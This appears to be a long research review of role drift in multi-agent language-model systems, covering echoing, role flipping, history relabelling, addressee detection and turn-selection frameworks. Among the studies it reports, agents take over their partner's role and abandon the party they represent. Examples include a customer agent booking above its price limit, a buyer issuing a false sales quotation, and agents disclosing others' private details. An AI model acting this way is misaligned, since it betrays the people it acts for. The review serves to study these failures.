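With only two agents, software could produce one agent's history from the other's by swapping the "user" and "assistant" labels. That stops working when a third agent joins. Coder's history might label messages from both Planner and Reviewer as "user", and the labels wouldn't show which of those messages to change to "assistant" for Planner. A neutral history avoids this because it records who sent each message.

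Luo and Laban extend the definition to larger groups by giving each partner a separate tag or by using a single OTHER tag for everyone except the reader. With the single tag, Coder would again be unable to tell Planner from Reviewer. Luo and Laban tested only pairs, so they have no results for either version.

The projection changes the labels and leaves the words alone, so it does nothing to clarify an unclear "we".

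### What relabelling changed

Luo and Laban compared projection with plain concatenation, in which the Client received what they call a standard role-labelled transcript. They changed only the form of the history. They used 50 invented people, with three conversations each and at most 20 messages per conversation. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen-Plus, and the echoing test covered all nine pairings of these models.

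Echoing is the form of role drift in which an agent adopts its partner's role, language or aims. Other researchers have also found it in experiments with customer and seller agents. In an example from the concatenated conversations, the Client asks for help with financial planning and the Responder suggests starting with the basics. The Client then takes on the role of adviser and asks the Responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later, it tells the Responder, "I'm here for you."

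A conversation counted as echoing if at least one message fitted the partner's role better than the writer's. Two trained people and a language model, Qwen-max, assessed the conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each found echoing.

| Client's model | Responder's model | Concatenation, people | Concatenation, automatic judge | Projection, people | Projection, automatic judge |
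|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 76 | 0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 63 | 64 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen | 57 | 52 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 41 | 32 | 0 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | Qwen | 24 | 20 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen | DeepSeek | 33 | 22 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 19 | 16 | 0 | 7.2 |

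People found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations under concatenation, depending on the pairing, and in none under projection. The average under concatenation was 67% when the Client was GPT-4o-mini, 26% when it was DeepSeek and 20% when it was Qwen.

Luo and Laban also measured slower changes in the Client's character. At intervals, they asked it about its values, how it coped with stress and what motivated it, without adding the questions to the conversation. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with the Client's answer from before the conversation. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it ranges from 0, when the lists point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

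Projection reduced drift only slightly. When the same model played both roles, the average reductions ranged from 0.006 to 0.042. Eight of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, and the exception was DeepSeek's answers about motivation. The largest reduction was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress. A Client could evidently give similar answers about its values and feelings while behaving like an adviser in the conversation.

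### How far to trust the zero

The automatic judge still flagged echoing in between 3% and 24% of the projected conversations, which conflicts with the claim that projection had eliminated it. Averaged over the nine pairings, the share it flagged fell from 33% to 11%, but for a DeepSeek Client with a GPT-4o-mini Responder it rose from 4% to 7%.

These flags may be false alarms. Although people confirmed 97.4% of the judge's flags in a sample of concatenated conversations, the judge may still have wrongly flagged a sizeable share of the conversations that didn't echo. Luo and Laban also report that it found 86.1% of the echoing conversations and agreed with people 86% of the time. All three figures fit a sample of 50 conversations, of which 43 echoed and seven did not. The judge would have wrongly flagged one of those seven, or about 14%, and could plausibly have made mistakes at a similar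 rate on the projected conversations, but seven conversations are far too few to estimate that rate reliably.

The human checks also differed between the two conditions. Luo and Laban write that people read all the projected conversations but only a random 50 per pairing under concatenation. But in a note to their results, they write that people checked only the conversations the judge had flagged. The note can't be right about concatenation, because people found more echoing than the judge did in eight of the nine pairings. If it were right about projection, people could not have found any echoing that the judge had missed.

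Even the number of projected conversations is uncertain, because rates such as 7.2% and 12.5% don't give a whole number of conversations out of 150. Luo and Laban set the models to choose the most probable wording every time, which normally makes repeated runs very similar, so the three conversations for each invented person may provide little more evidence than one.

The choice of baseline matters more to builders. Luo and Laban don't specify exactly which labels the Client received under concatenation, but in discussing possible causes, they describe a shared transcript whose labels don't match the agent's point of view, like the copy of Planner's history that went to Coder. Builders can already avoid this by swapping the labels for each agent, and Google's kit adds a note of who spoke. The experiment is good evidence that a badly labelled history can make an agent take over its partner's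 role, but it doesn't show that projection works better than these simpler precautions.

### When the wording outweighs the label

Correct labels may not be enough for a model to tell its own words from another agent's, because it also responds to how a text is written. Ye and colleagues studied this using models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They placed the same web passages under five labels, including one for the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from how the labels changed the activations.

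Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all the labels removed, the average was still 83%, so the style of the text alone had put the model into almost the same internal state as the label. They also found that style can override the label when the two indicate different speakers.

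This could be a particular problem for agents that run on the same model, because they tend to write alike. Planner's message might resemble Coder's output even when it is labelled "user". Ye and colleagues did not test messages between cooperating agents, and Luo and Laban's results support this idea only weakly. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Clients echoed most when the Responder ran on the same model, but Qwen Clients echoed most with DeepSeek. Labels clearly still have some effect, since relabelling greatly reduced echoing.

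An agent that has to play a customer faces a further difficulty because its model has learned to be an assistant. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They removed reflections that didn't fit the role, then subtracted the model's average activations for the assistant's reflections from those for the user's. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that represents the user's role.

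Jeong and colleagues made the model write more like a user by adding this direction to its activations. An automatic judge scored how much the model's requests resembled a real user's, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score rose from 1.51 to 3.76 at the most responsive layer. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 1.05. Most of the assistant-like traits they examined, such as being cooperative and accommodating, pointed modestly away from the user direction.

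The activations also moved away from the user's role as simulated conversations went on, which fits the way SPASM's Clients slipped into giving advice. Strengthening the direction is a crude remedy, because it made the model abandon conversations more often but hardly improved its predictions of when a real user would leave. In simulated tutoring sessions, it also exaggerated the instructed behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users.

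Relabelling can't remove this difficulty. Even when the software labels every message correctly, a customer agent's own messages carry the label "assistant" in its history. The agent is instructed to complain, hesitate or walk away, but its model has learned to write helpful answers under that label.

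## Can models tell which messages are addressed to them?

Even when the labels show that Planner wrote "You can go ahead", Coder has to decide whether the message is meant for Coder. Researchers call this task addressee detection. An agent on a shared channel can err by responding to a message meant for someone else (a false alarm) or by staying silent when a message was meant for it (a miss).

In a chat, both errors usually do little harm. A needless reply is a nuisance, and a person who gets no answer can ask again. The harm differs much more when the response is an action. The old table stays in place for another hour if Coder wrongly stays silent, but the data may be lost if Reviewer wrongly goes ahead.

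Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and the probability that the message is for the agent is p. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and staying silent has an expected cost of pM, so the agent should respond only if

p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly acting on a message is as bad as wrongly ignoring it, a model should act when the probability that the message is addressed to it is above 0.5. If a wrongful deletion is 99 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 0.99. Asking "Do you mean me?" is often better than either acting on the message or ignoring it, but most experiments don't give models that option.

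### Two people and an agent in a room

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) tested addressee detection in simulated 3D rooms, each with two people and one agent. The study used 40 generated conversations of 30 turns each. A program chose who each turn was addressed to, and a language model wrote the words. After each turn, the agent had to respond or stay silent.

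Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested three models small enough to run on one graphics card: Qwen 3.6, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3. The wording made the addressee clear in 880 turns, of which 240 were meant for the agent and 640 for the other person. Qwen correctly chose whether to respond in 99.5% of these turns and Mistral in 98.6%. Nemotron answered every turn meant for it but also 61.9% of those meant for the other person, including "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones." It was right in about 55% of the clear turns, whereas never responding would have been right in 73%. The researchers left Nemotron out of the remaining analyses.

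The other 320 turns were ambiguous, and half were meant for the agent. Four people who read 35 of them identified the addressee 54.5% of the time, no better than chance. Qwen did about as well, mostly by staying silent. Its overall scores imply that it answered only about one in eight of the ambiguous turns meant for it.

The researchers then added a line to each turn that gave the people's distances and where they were looking, such as "Tom 4.6m, looking at you". The speaker faced the intended addressee in 200 ambiguous turns and the other party in 120. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the agent also had the speaker's profile. Results were similar when it had both people's profiles.

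| Model | Speaker faces | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Intended addressee | 56.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen | Other party | 55.0 | 9.2 |
| Mistral | Intended addressee | 70.0 | 96.5 |
| Mistral | Other party | 62.5 | 11.7 |

The models mostly relied on the line saying where the speaker was facing. Calling this an error is a little harsh, because the wording gave no clue and the line was the best evidence available. People given the line seem to have relied on it less than the models did, since they were correct only 71.6% of the time on 25 turns where it pointed to the right addressee.

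Warnings had little effect on Qwen, the only model that received them. When told that orientation was "often informative but sometimes wrong", it followed a misleading line 85.0% of the time, down from 90.8% with no warning. A stronger warning, to rely on the conversation if the two conflicted, lowered this to 81.7%. Both warnings also made Qwen less accurate when the line was right. Over all 320 ambiguous turns, it was correct about 66% of the time with no warning or the milder one, and 64% with the stronger one.

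Over all 1,200 turns, the line raised Qwen's recall (the share of turns meant for it that it answered) from 64.5% to 84.8%, but lowered its precision (the share of its responses that were to turns meant for it) from 97.7% to 86.5%. Qwen answered about 81 more turns that were meant for it and about 47 more that were not. The line therefore does more harm than good if answering a turn meant for someone else is over 1.7 times as harmful as missing a turn meant for Qwen, which could easily be the case when the agent can delete data.

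A second experiment examined the agent's answers when one person asked about the other. When Qwen had only the questioner's profile, it used the questioner's details instead of the other person's in 29.8% of its answers. With both profiles, this fell to 6.5%, but 45.3% of its answers contained something about the other person that had never come up in the conversation. The figure for Mistral was 25.9%.

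Telling Qwen to use only what people had said aloud cut these disclosures from 47.5% to 24.4% of its answers to questions about unrevealed details. A stricter confidentiality rule cut them to 8.8%, but Qwen then also refused many questions whose answers were already public. The models almost never attributed one person's details to the other, but they had trouble judging what they could repeat to whom.

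The speakers in this study represented people, and only one agent was in the room, so applying the results to messages between agents is an inference. Agents don't face one another, but software can add a recipient's name to a message. If models follow that name as readily as they followed the orientation line, a wrong name would mislead them just as badly.

### Requests that don't name the agent

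Planner's message is harder than most of the clear turns because it contains no name. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a name helps. They wrote 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk near an assistant called Aria, and one of them asks Aria for something. In one version of each scene the request names Aria, and in the other the context shows who the request is for.

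Given transcripts with the speakers' names, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that didn't. Unlike Al-Ratrout and colleagues' ambiguous turns, these requests were meant to have an identifiable addressee, so failing to respond is more clearly a mistake. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two versions, because Ma and colleagues sometimes had to rewrite the preceding turn too.

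They also tested eight systems that listen and speak directly. The best, MiniCPM-o 4.5, spoke after about 95% of the requests to Aria in both versions and wrongly spoke after only 4.0% of the requests meant for other people or devices, but its answers were correct less than half the time. PersonaPlex spoke after nearly every request but also during almost every turn when it should have been silent.

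Sometimes the only clue to the addressee is each agent's job. Coder can work out that "you" probably means Coder because its job is to make the changes. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan et al., 2026) tested a similar inference with a game for three simulated people and a voice agent. The players form two teams, each with a leader and a follower, and whenever a leader speaks, the other team's follower has to reply. The agent therefore has to remember its role and recognise who has just spoken. Current voice agents scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the difficulty may be telling voices apart, which agents don't have to do when they exchange labelled text.

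A message can also be relevant to an agent without being for it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (*When Should AI Chime In?*, 2026) gave 15 models useful messages to add to real group chats and asked them when to post each one. Each chat's members had already marked when they would have welcomed the message. When the models saw the chat one turn at a time, they chose a turn that someone considered ideal in 19.0% of cases and posted too early in 46.4%. People from outside the group did only slightly better, at 23.7% and 39.7%.

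In 92.8% of their written justifications for posting, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and in 0.14% they explicitly weighed waiting. This habit is worrying for agents on Planner's channel, because the old table is relevant to both Coder and Reviewer, and Planner's permission doesn't apply until the backup is finished. But volunteering information is different from acting on an instruction, and models may be more willing to wait before acting on an instruction.

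### One "you" or several

In a conversation between two participants, "you" nearly always means the other one. With three participants, a speaker can address either of the others or both. English uses "you" in all these cases, while German has "du" for one familiar person and "ihr" for several.

"You" has as many possible referents on a channel as "we" does, and each new participant adds more. On Planner's channel there are seven: three individuals and four groups of two or more. With a separate plural "you", Coder and Reviewer could tell whether Planner was addressing more than one participant, but they still couldn't tell which one a singular "you" meant.

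Telling an individual addressee from a group is hard. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,051 utterances from recorded meetings of four people. For each utterance, a model had to identify the addressee as one of the four participants, the group or nobody in particular. Always choosing the group would have been right 47.6% of the time. The language models scored between 32.1% and 55.7%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. A much simpler classifier, trained on features such as whether the utterance contained "you", its length and who had spoken before, scored 56.4%.

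People find this difficult too. On a subset of the meetings, they were right 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini. The people weren't native English speakers, so native speakers might have done better. The answers used for scoring are also uncertain. When trained annotators labeled addressees in these recordings, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.82 for labeling the uses of "we" in German parliamentary speeches.

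Without earlier messages, Gemini's accuracy on the subset fell from 61.4% to 38.3%. Qwen3-14B improved sharply with one or two previous utterances and kept improving up to about 40. An agent that receives "You can go ahead" without the preceding discussion is therefore likely to have more trouble telling whether the message is meant for it than one that has followed the channel.

Knowing who is speaking helps much less. In *BEARING*, Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026) used microphones to locate the speaker and marked the location on video frames for a model. Over 9,498 utterances, the marks raised the model's accuracy at identifying the speaker from 54% to 74% but changed its accuracy at identifying the addressee by only about two points. The transcript alone was about as useful as the video for finding the addressee. They conclude that telling one addressee from a group depends more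 on the words than on where people are.

Older models also struggled with groups of three. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which recognised the addressee of an explicit question but overlooked individual addressees in other cases. Al-Ratrout and colleagues report its accuracy as 80.9%, only slightly above the 80.6% that always giving the most common answer would have scored.

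These studies differ in language, material and models, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much harder each extra participant makes the task. Shih and colleagues chose four participants because they considered three too close to a two-way conversation and worried that with more than four, the longer recordings would mainly test the models' memory.

False alarms matter more in a larger group because each message has more bystanders. Suppose every bystander wrongly responds to 4% of the messages it sees. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one responds is 4% with one bystander and about 34% with ten. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case fewer messages would get a wrong response, but several agents would respond to those messages at once.

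### Who gets the next turn

Many software frameworks for building multi-agent systems don't let each agent decide when to speak. In AG2's *GroupChat*, a manager chooses one agent to write a message, then broadcasts that message to all the others. A message containing "you" therefore reaches every other agent, even though only one will get the next turn.

The simplest rule is a fixed order. In sample code for its Agent Framework, Microsoft uses the round number to pick the next name on the list, so the last message doesn't affect the choice. If the order is Planner, Coder, Reviewer, then Coder gets the turn after Planner says "You can go ahead once I have backed it up". Coder is probably the right agent, but only by luck, and the backup may not exist yet. If Coder replies that it will wait, Reviewer goes next, sees an unused permission, and may drop the table.

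A second option is to have a language model read the shared conversation and select the next speaker, as Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* does. This model has to work out who "you" is, and will probably choose Coder if it has a description of each agent's job. But Planner may need the next turn to make the backup. An optional setting prevents the same agent from speaking twice in a row, and with it on, the selector would have to give the turn to an agent that should be waiting.

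The selector may also fail to name anyone. AG2 then sends it a reminder with a list of rules, the last of which is to choose the first speaker name that appears in the context. If the user opened the conversation with "Reviewer, please check everything Planner and Coder do," the selector could follow that rule and give Reviewer the turn after Planner's message. The rule makes it more likely that some agent will act, even if it is the wrong one.

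Even a sensible selection can mislead the agent that gets the turn. The selector might choose Reviewer to comment on the plan, but unless the software passes on that reason, Reviewer only learns that it has the turn and that the latest message reads "You can go ahead".

Builders can also restrict turns to agents that a message names. Planner's message names no one, so neither Coder nor Reviewer would get a turn, and the table would stay where it is until somebody noticed. Writing "@Coder, you can go ahead" would fix this. But if Planner added "and @Reviewer will check it afterwards", a simple rule would give both agents a turn straight away. For this reason, Ma and colleagues put turns that mention the assistant without asking it for anything in a separate category, and count silence as the correct response.

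Finally, the software can let each agent decide for itself whether to reply. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that a message in a text chat is complete as soon as it appears, so agents can't listen for the end of a turn and must continually decide whether to contribute. After Planner's message, Coder and Reviewer might both start deleting the table before either sees the other's reply, or each might leave the job to the other. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies the second problem, known as diffusion of responsibility, and concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

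Agents that act at the same time can block each other even when no pronoun is unclear. In *DPBench* (2026), agents compete for shared resources and can deadlock, each waiting for another to release one. Four of the six agents tested had no deadlocks when they acted one at a time. With simultaneous action, one model deadlocked in 90% of runs with five agents but only 10% with ten, so a larger group isn't always worse. A paragraph of instructions on the order for taking resources reduced that model's deadlocks to zero. A similar standing rule on Planner's channel might be that only Coder may drop tables, so Reviewer should not act even if it interpreted "you" as including it.

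## Why do agents take over their partner's role?

When two agents talk for a long time, one may take over the other's role. An agent that starts as a customer may end up offering the seller a room, and an agent told to carry out instructions may start giving them. Builders therefore can't count on a rule that only the Coder agent may drop tables to protect the database, because the rule works only while the Reviewer agent keeps acting as a reviewer.

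### Role flipping in 2023 and 2024

Researchers noticed the problem soon after they began letting chat models talk to each other. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) paired two GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. The "AI user" played someone with a need, such as a stock trader, and gave instructions one at a time. The "AI assistant" played someone with a skill, such as a Python programmer, and carried out the instructions. In some conversations, the assistant suddenly began to instruct the user, and the user obeyed. *CAMEL* calls this role flipping.

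Li, Hammoud and colleagues relied mostly on wording to keep agents in their roles. Each agent's instructions began by stating both roles, followed by "Never flip roles!" The assistant's version added "Never instruct me!" The "me" is strange because it refers to the other agent, not the builder who wrote the instructions, so the model had to read them as if its partner were speaking. They also advised against letting the assistant ask questions, which they thought could start a reversal, and their software ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction. They don't compare how often roles flipped with and without these measures, so it isn't clear how much the wording helped.

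*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) looked for role flips in CAMEL's conversations. In one, an accountant was supposed to instruct an actor who was helping with financial reports. By the ninth message the accountant was promising to enter the expenses, and the actor replied by asking for the next request. Flips were rare in the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole collection.

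Das and colleagues suggest that models find a role harder to keep as a conversation grows. The averages alone don't establish that, because a longer conversation also has more messages in which a flip can happen. Suppose every message carried the same small risk. Conversations with a flip would then have an average length of

μ + σ²/μ

where μ is the mean length of all conversations and σ is the standard deviation. With a mean of 14.4, a standard deviation of about 9 would be enough to give 20.1, which is quite possible when conversations can run to 40 messages. The scarcity of early flips is better evidence that the risk grows. Something other than length also matters, since the rate differed as much as tenfold between occupations whose conversations were about equally long.

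Two other studies found that agents drift from their instructions more generally. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that when two copies of a model talked for eight rounds under different instructions, an agent gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow its partner's. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared drift in nine models by having pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes.

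### Customers and sellers

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) measured how often an agent takes over its partner's role when the two want different things. A customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals, tools and score to maximise, and at most about 12 turns. It could see the other agent's messages but not its tools, score or reasoning. One hotel customer, for example, wanted a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gained a point for every dollar below that limit and lost one for every dollar above. The hotel agent scored points for profit.

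The researchers combined 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, making 66 configurations. The customers ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and some of the 22 versions are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent's role had three wordings. The researchers report at least ten runs per configuration and over 2,500 conversations in total. Ten runs of every combination of customer, seller, product and wording would have required 5,940 conversations, so the rate for one model in one setting may be based on few conversations.

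GPT-4o judged each conversation that ended in a deal, reporting whether an agent had echoed, which one, and in which message the echoing began. People who reviewed a sample without seeing its verdicts agreed with it 91.1% of the time. Shekkizhar and colleagues report a sample of 150, but no whole number out of 150 rounds to 91.1%. The printed results fit a sample of 90 exactly, with agreement on 82.

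On a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations, fewer than an OpenAI model listed as GPT-120B (38.3%), Claude Haiku (40.9%) or GPT-4.1 (46.2%). Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that GPT-4o may have missed cases and that the true rates could be higher, but their own human check doesn't support this. If the sample was 90, people confirmed 39 of the 45 conversations that GPT-4o had flagged and found echoing in only two of the 45 it had not flagged. Applying those proportions to its 28.0% gives a corrected rate of about 27%. GPT-4o's total was probably close to what people would have found, although two missed cases are too few to be sure.

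### How often the agents echoed

The rates varied enormously with the customer's model.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the product |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the product |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the product |

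Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had roughly mid-range echoing rates, but each model's rate varied by about 43 percentage points between products. Most models echoed least when buying supplies. The two Llama models echoed less than several larger and more capable ones, so echoing isn't simply a weakness of small models.

Letting models reason before answering made little difference to echoing. It occurred in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and about 32.8% with it, and the rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort were within 0.2 points of each other. The two averages cover partly different models, because GPT-4o and Llama have no reasoning mode and o3 always reasons, but models that can run with or without reasoning didn't improve much with it either. This may be because the written reasoning rarely included a check such as "As a customer agent, I should focus on...".

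On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash began echoing at turn 6.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.9, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which seldom echoed, did so around turns 3 and 4. Shekkizhar and colleagues link the late start to the growing length of the conversation. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so echoing typically began near the end, when the agents were settling the deal. Sellers confirm deals, so a customer agent may start echoing then because of what is being discussed rather than because its instructions are far back in the history. Comparing conversations of the same length that reach the deal at different points could distinguish the two explanations.

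In a fourth setting, a patient agent consulted a doctor agent, and echoing was much rarer. It appeared only with GPT-5 (2%), Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%). In one conversation, the doctor ordered tests, and the patient responded by interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor, adding that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Both pronouns are wrong, because "your" assigns the patient's diabetes to the doctor and "we" includes the patient among the medical staff.

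Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed almost three times as often with a doctor as with a seller. They acknowledge that echoing is harder to recognise in a consultation, since a well-informed patient can reasonably discuss test results.

All of these models now have successors, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 shows how much a rate can change within one company's models. In 2026, Luo and Laban found echoing in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus when histories were badly labelled, which partly extends the finding to newer models.

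### One hotel booking

In a conversation between a Gemini 2.5 Flash customer and a GPT-4o hotel agent, the hotel agent says late checkout would raise the price of Room 103 by $20, to $160 a night, and asks whether to go ahead. A customer could accept, refuse or haggle.

The customer agent instead replies, "I've saved that offer for you." It tells the hotel agent that "you'll be getting" the room, with a king-size bed, Wi-Fi, a desk and late checkout, and asks whether the hotel agent needs anything else or would like to finalise the booking. The hotel agent doesn't point out that it is the seller, and confirms the booking at $160.

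The first half of the reply may be true, because customer agents had a tool for storing offers. The mistake is in "for you", which is addressed to the hotel agent but only makes sense if "you" is a guest. The customer agent has all the facts about the room right but has swapped the buyer and the seller.

If this customer had the example instructions that Shekkizhar and colleagues print, the booking was bad for it. Late checkout added three points to its score, but the extra $20 took away 20, for a net loss of 17, and put the price $10 over the limit. We can't tell from the conversation whether a customer that stayed in its role would have refused. But this customer asked the hotel agent to decide, which left nobody to refuse on the guest's behalf.

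### Why a completed sale can hide the fault

A booking system would have recorded that conversation as a success. Shekkizhar and colleagues counted a run as complete if the agents made a booking, sold a car or agreed a contract, and 93.2% of runs met that standard. This standard did not depend on which agent was acting for whom, or on whether the terms suited the customer.

The 93% figure is the share of all runs that reached a deal, not the share of conversations with echoing that did. The judge evaluated only completed conversations, so the echoing rates leave out any in which agents became so confused that the deal fell through. The experiment therefore shows that agents can finish a task after losing their roles, but it can't show whether echoing makes them less likely to finish.

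Echoes also differ in how much harm they do. In another hotel conversation, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro negotiated a room down to $140, gave its name as John Smith and received a confirmation. It then congratulated "Mr. Smith" on his reservation and said "we look forward to welcoming you", as if it were the hotel. The slip was absurd but harmless, because the price was already settled.

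In a car sale, echoing may even have helped the customer. The seller asked $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer replied like a dealer, offering to "include the backup camera for you" for a total of $35,000. The seller accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

In a more worrying case, a buyer of battery cells, running on o3 at high reasoning effort, sent the seller a formal sales proposal after the seller explained that its catalogue lacked the details. The buyer offered 100,000 cells at $3.20 each and promised delivery within 25 days. A buyer has no factory to make the cells, and another agent could easily mistake the proposal for a real quotation.

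The judge counts all four conversations equally. An echoing rate of 30% means that in 30% of conversations an agent spoke or acted in its partner's role at least once. To measure the harm from echoing, researchers would have to compare the customers' scores in conversations with and without it, for the same model and product. Shekkizhar and colleagues say that outcomes varied widely within a single setup, but they don't give that comparison.

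### Stronger prompts, reminders and a role field

The simplest remedy tried was to describe the customer's role more fully. The shortest version only named the role. The next told the customer agent to act like someone who needs a room and wants the best value. The longest also told the agent that it represented "the customer's interests only" and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Some models improved a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations whichever version it had.

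Shekkizhar and colleagues changed only the opening lines of the instructions, which is too little to support their conclusion that poorly specified roles don't cause echoing. Further down, all three versions told the hotel customer, "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments." Guests don't normally assign rooms, and the hotel agent had almost the same line. The term "customer agent" is also unclear, since it could mean an agent who acts for a customer or one who works in customer service. The longest version told the agent that it was booking "for yourself", while the text below still said it was booking on behalf of a human. Better instructions might not have stopped the echoing, but this experiment didn't really test them.

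A second remedy, called identity refresh, backfired. Every few turns, the software added a reminder to the end of the agent's latest message in its history, with the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and the instruction itself, such as "You are a customer agent." The customer agent then began to write the heading and instruction at the end of the messages it sent its partner. In the printed example, it had already started to talk like the hotel, and the reminder didn't stop it.

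The customer agent probably copied the reminder because it appeared under the label "assistant", as if it were the agent's own habit. The wording may have added to the confusion. In the agent's instructions, "You are a customer agent" refers to the agent itself. At the end of a message to its partner, "you" would normally refer to the partner, which makes the hotel agent the customer. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they didn't test putting the reminder in a system message instead.

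The most successful remedy made the agent state its role in every reply. The agent had to fill in two fields, "role" and "message", and the software sent only the message to the partner. A model writes from beginning to end, so the agent had a statement of its role, such as "customer booking a hotel room", immediately before each message. With this format, agents echoed in about 9% of conversations.

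The echoing rates of 70% without the role field and 9% with it aren't comparable, because they cover different models. The test of the role field covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, since the Gemini 2.5 models couldn't combine tools with this reply format. Only the 70% figure therefore includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates of all. Before the change, the same GPT and Sonnet customers had rates much lower than 70%. GPT-4o averaged 33% over the three products, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never exceeded 13%. The role field probably did help, since Shekkizhar and colleagues report a large drop for the models they tested, but it's unknown whether it would help the models that echo most.

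### Why correct labels weren't enough

Luo and Laban offer three explanations for echoing: ambiguous labels, training for the assistant's side of a conversation, and feedback between the two agents. In their experiment, relabelling greatly reduced echoing, which mainly supports the first explanation.

The agents in the Salesforce experiment seem to have had correct labels from the start, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash customers echoed in about two-thirds of their conversations. Each agent kept a separate history, and the code for identity refresh treats the last message labeled "assistant" in that history as the agent's own. The partner's messages must therefore have had a different label, almost certainly "user", although Shekkizhar and colleagues don't say so explicitly. Li, Liu and colleagues also built each agent's history from its own point of view, and their agents still took on their partners'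 instructions.

Relabelling therefore can't fully solve the problem, because agents with correct histories can still lose their roles. It removes one cause, which may be the main one when software gives both agents the same copy of a conversation. The difference between the two experiments may come partly from the tasks, since Luo and Laban's agents had no deal to close and no competing scores. Luo and Laban also told the Responder to talk like an ordinary person, without structured advice or too much support, so its messages gave the Client fewer examples of an assistant's manner to imitate.

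Even a correct label can add to the confusion. The label "user" on the hotel agent's message shows the customer agent that someone else wrote it, but in training the same label also marks the person the model is supposed to help. In its written reasoning after one booking, a Gemini 2.5 Pro customer planned a polite farewell and decided that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score", where "the user" was the hotel agent it was meant to bargain with. Such reasoning isn't firm evidence of why a model acted as it did, and Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that much of it looked like justification after the fact. Still, this example fits the echoes, in which customers keep asking sellers whether they need anything else.

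A negotiating agent's message history needs to show who wrote each message and whether the agent works for that party. Ordinary role labels combine these two facts. A label that meant "another party, whose interests are not yours" would separate them, but neither team tested one.

### Training for one side of the conversation

Chat models learn the role of an assistant in training. An agent that plays a customer may fall back on that role because, unlike a hotel agent's or car dealer's, the customer's role isn't close to it.

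The strongest evidence for this is that customers did most of the echoing in all three sales settings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested 22 versions of the customer but only three of the seller, chosen partly because they seemed unlikely to echo. But one of those sellers was GPT-4o, which echoed in 58% of car sales as a customer. If it had been equally unreliable as a seller, sellers should have accounted for more of the echoing. A better test would have the same two models negotiate repeatedly and swap roles each time.

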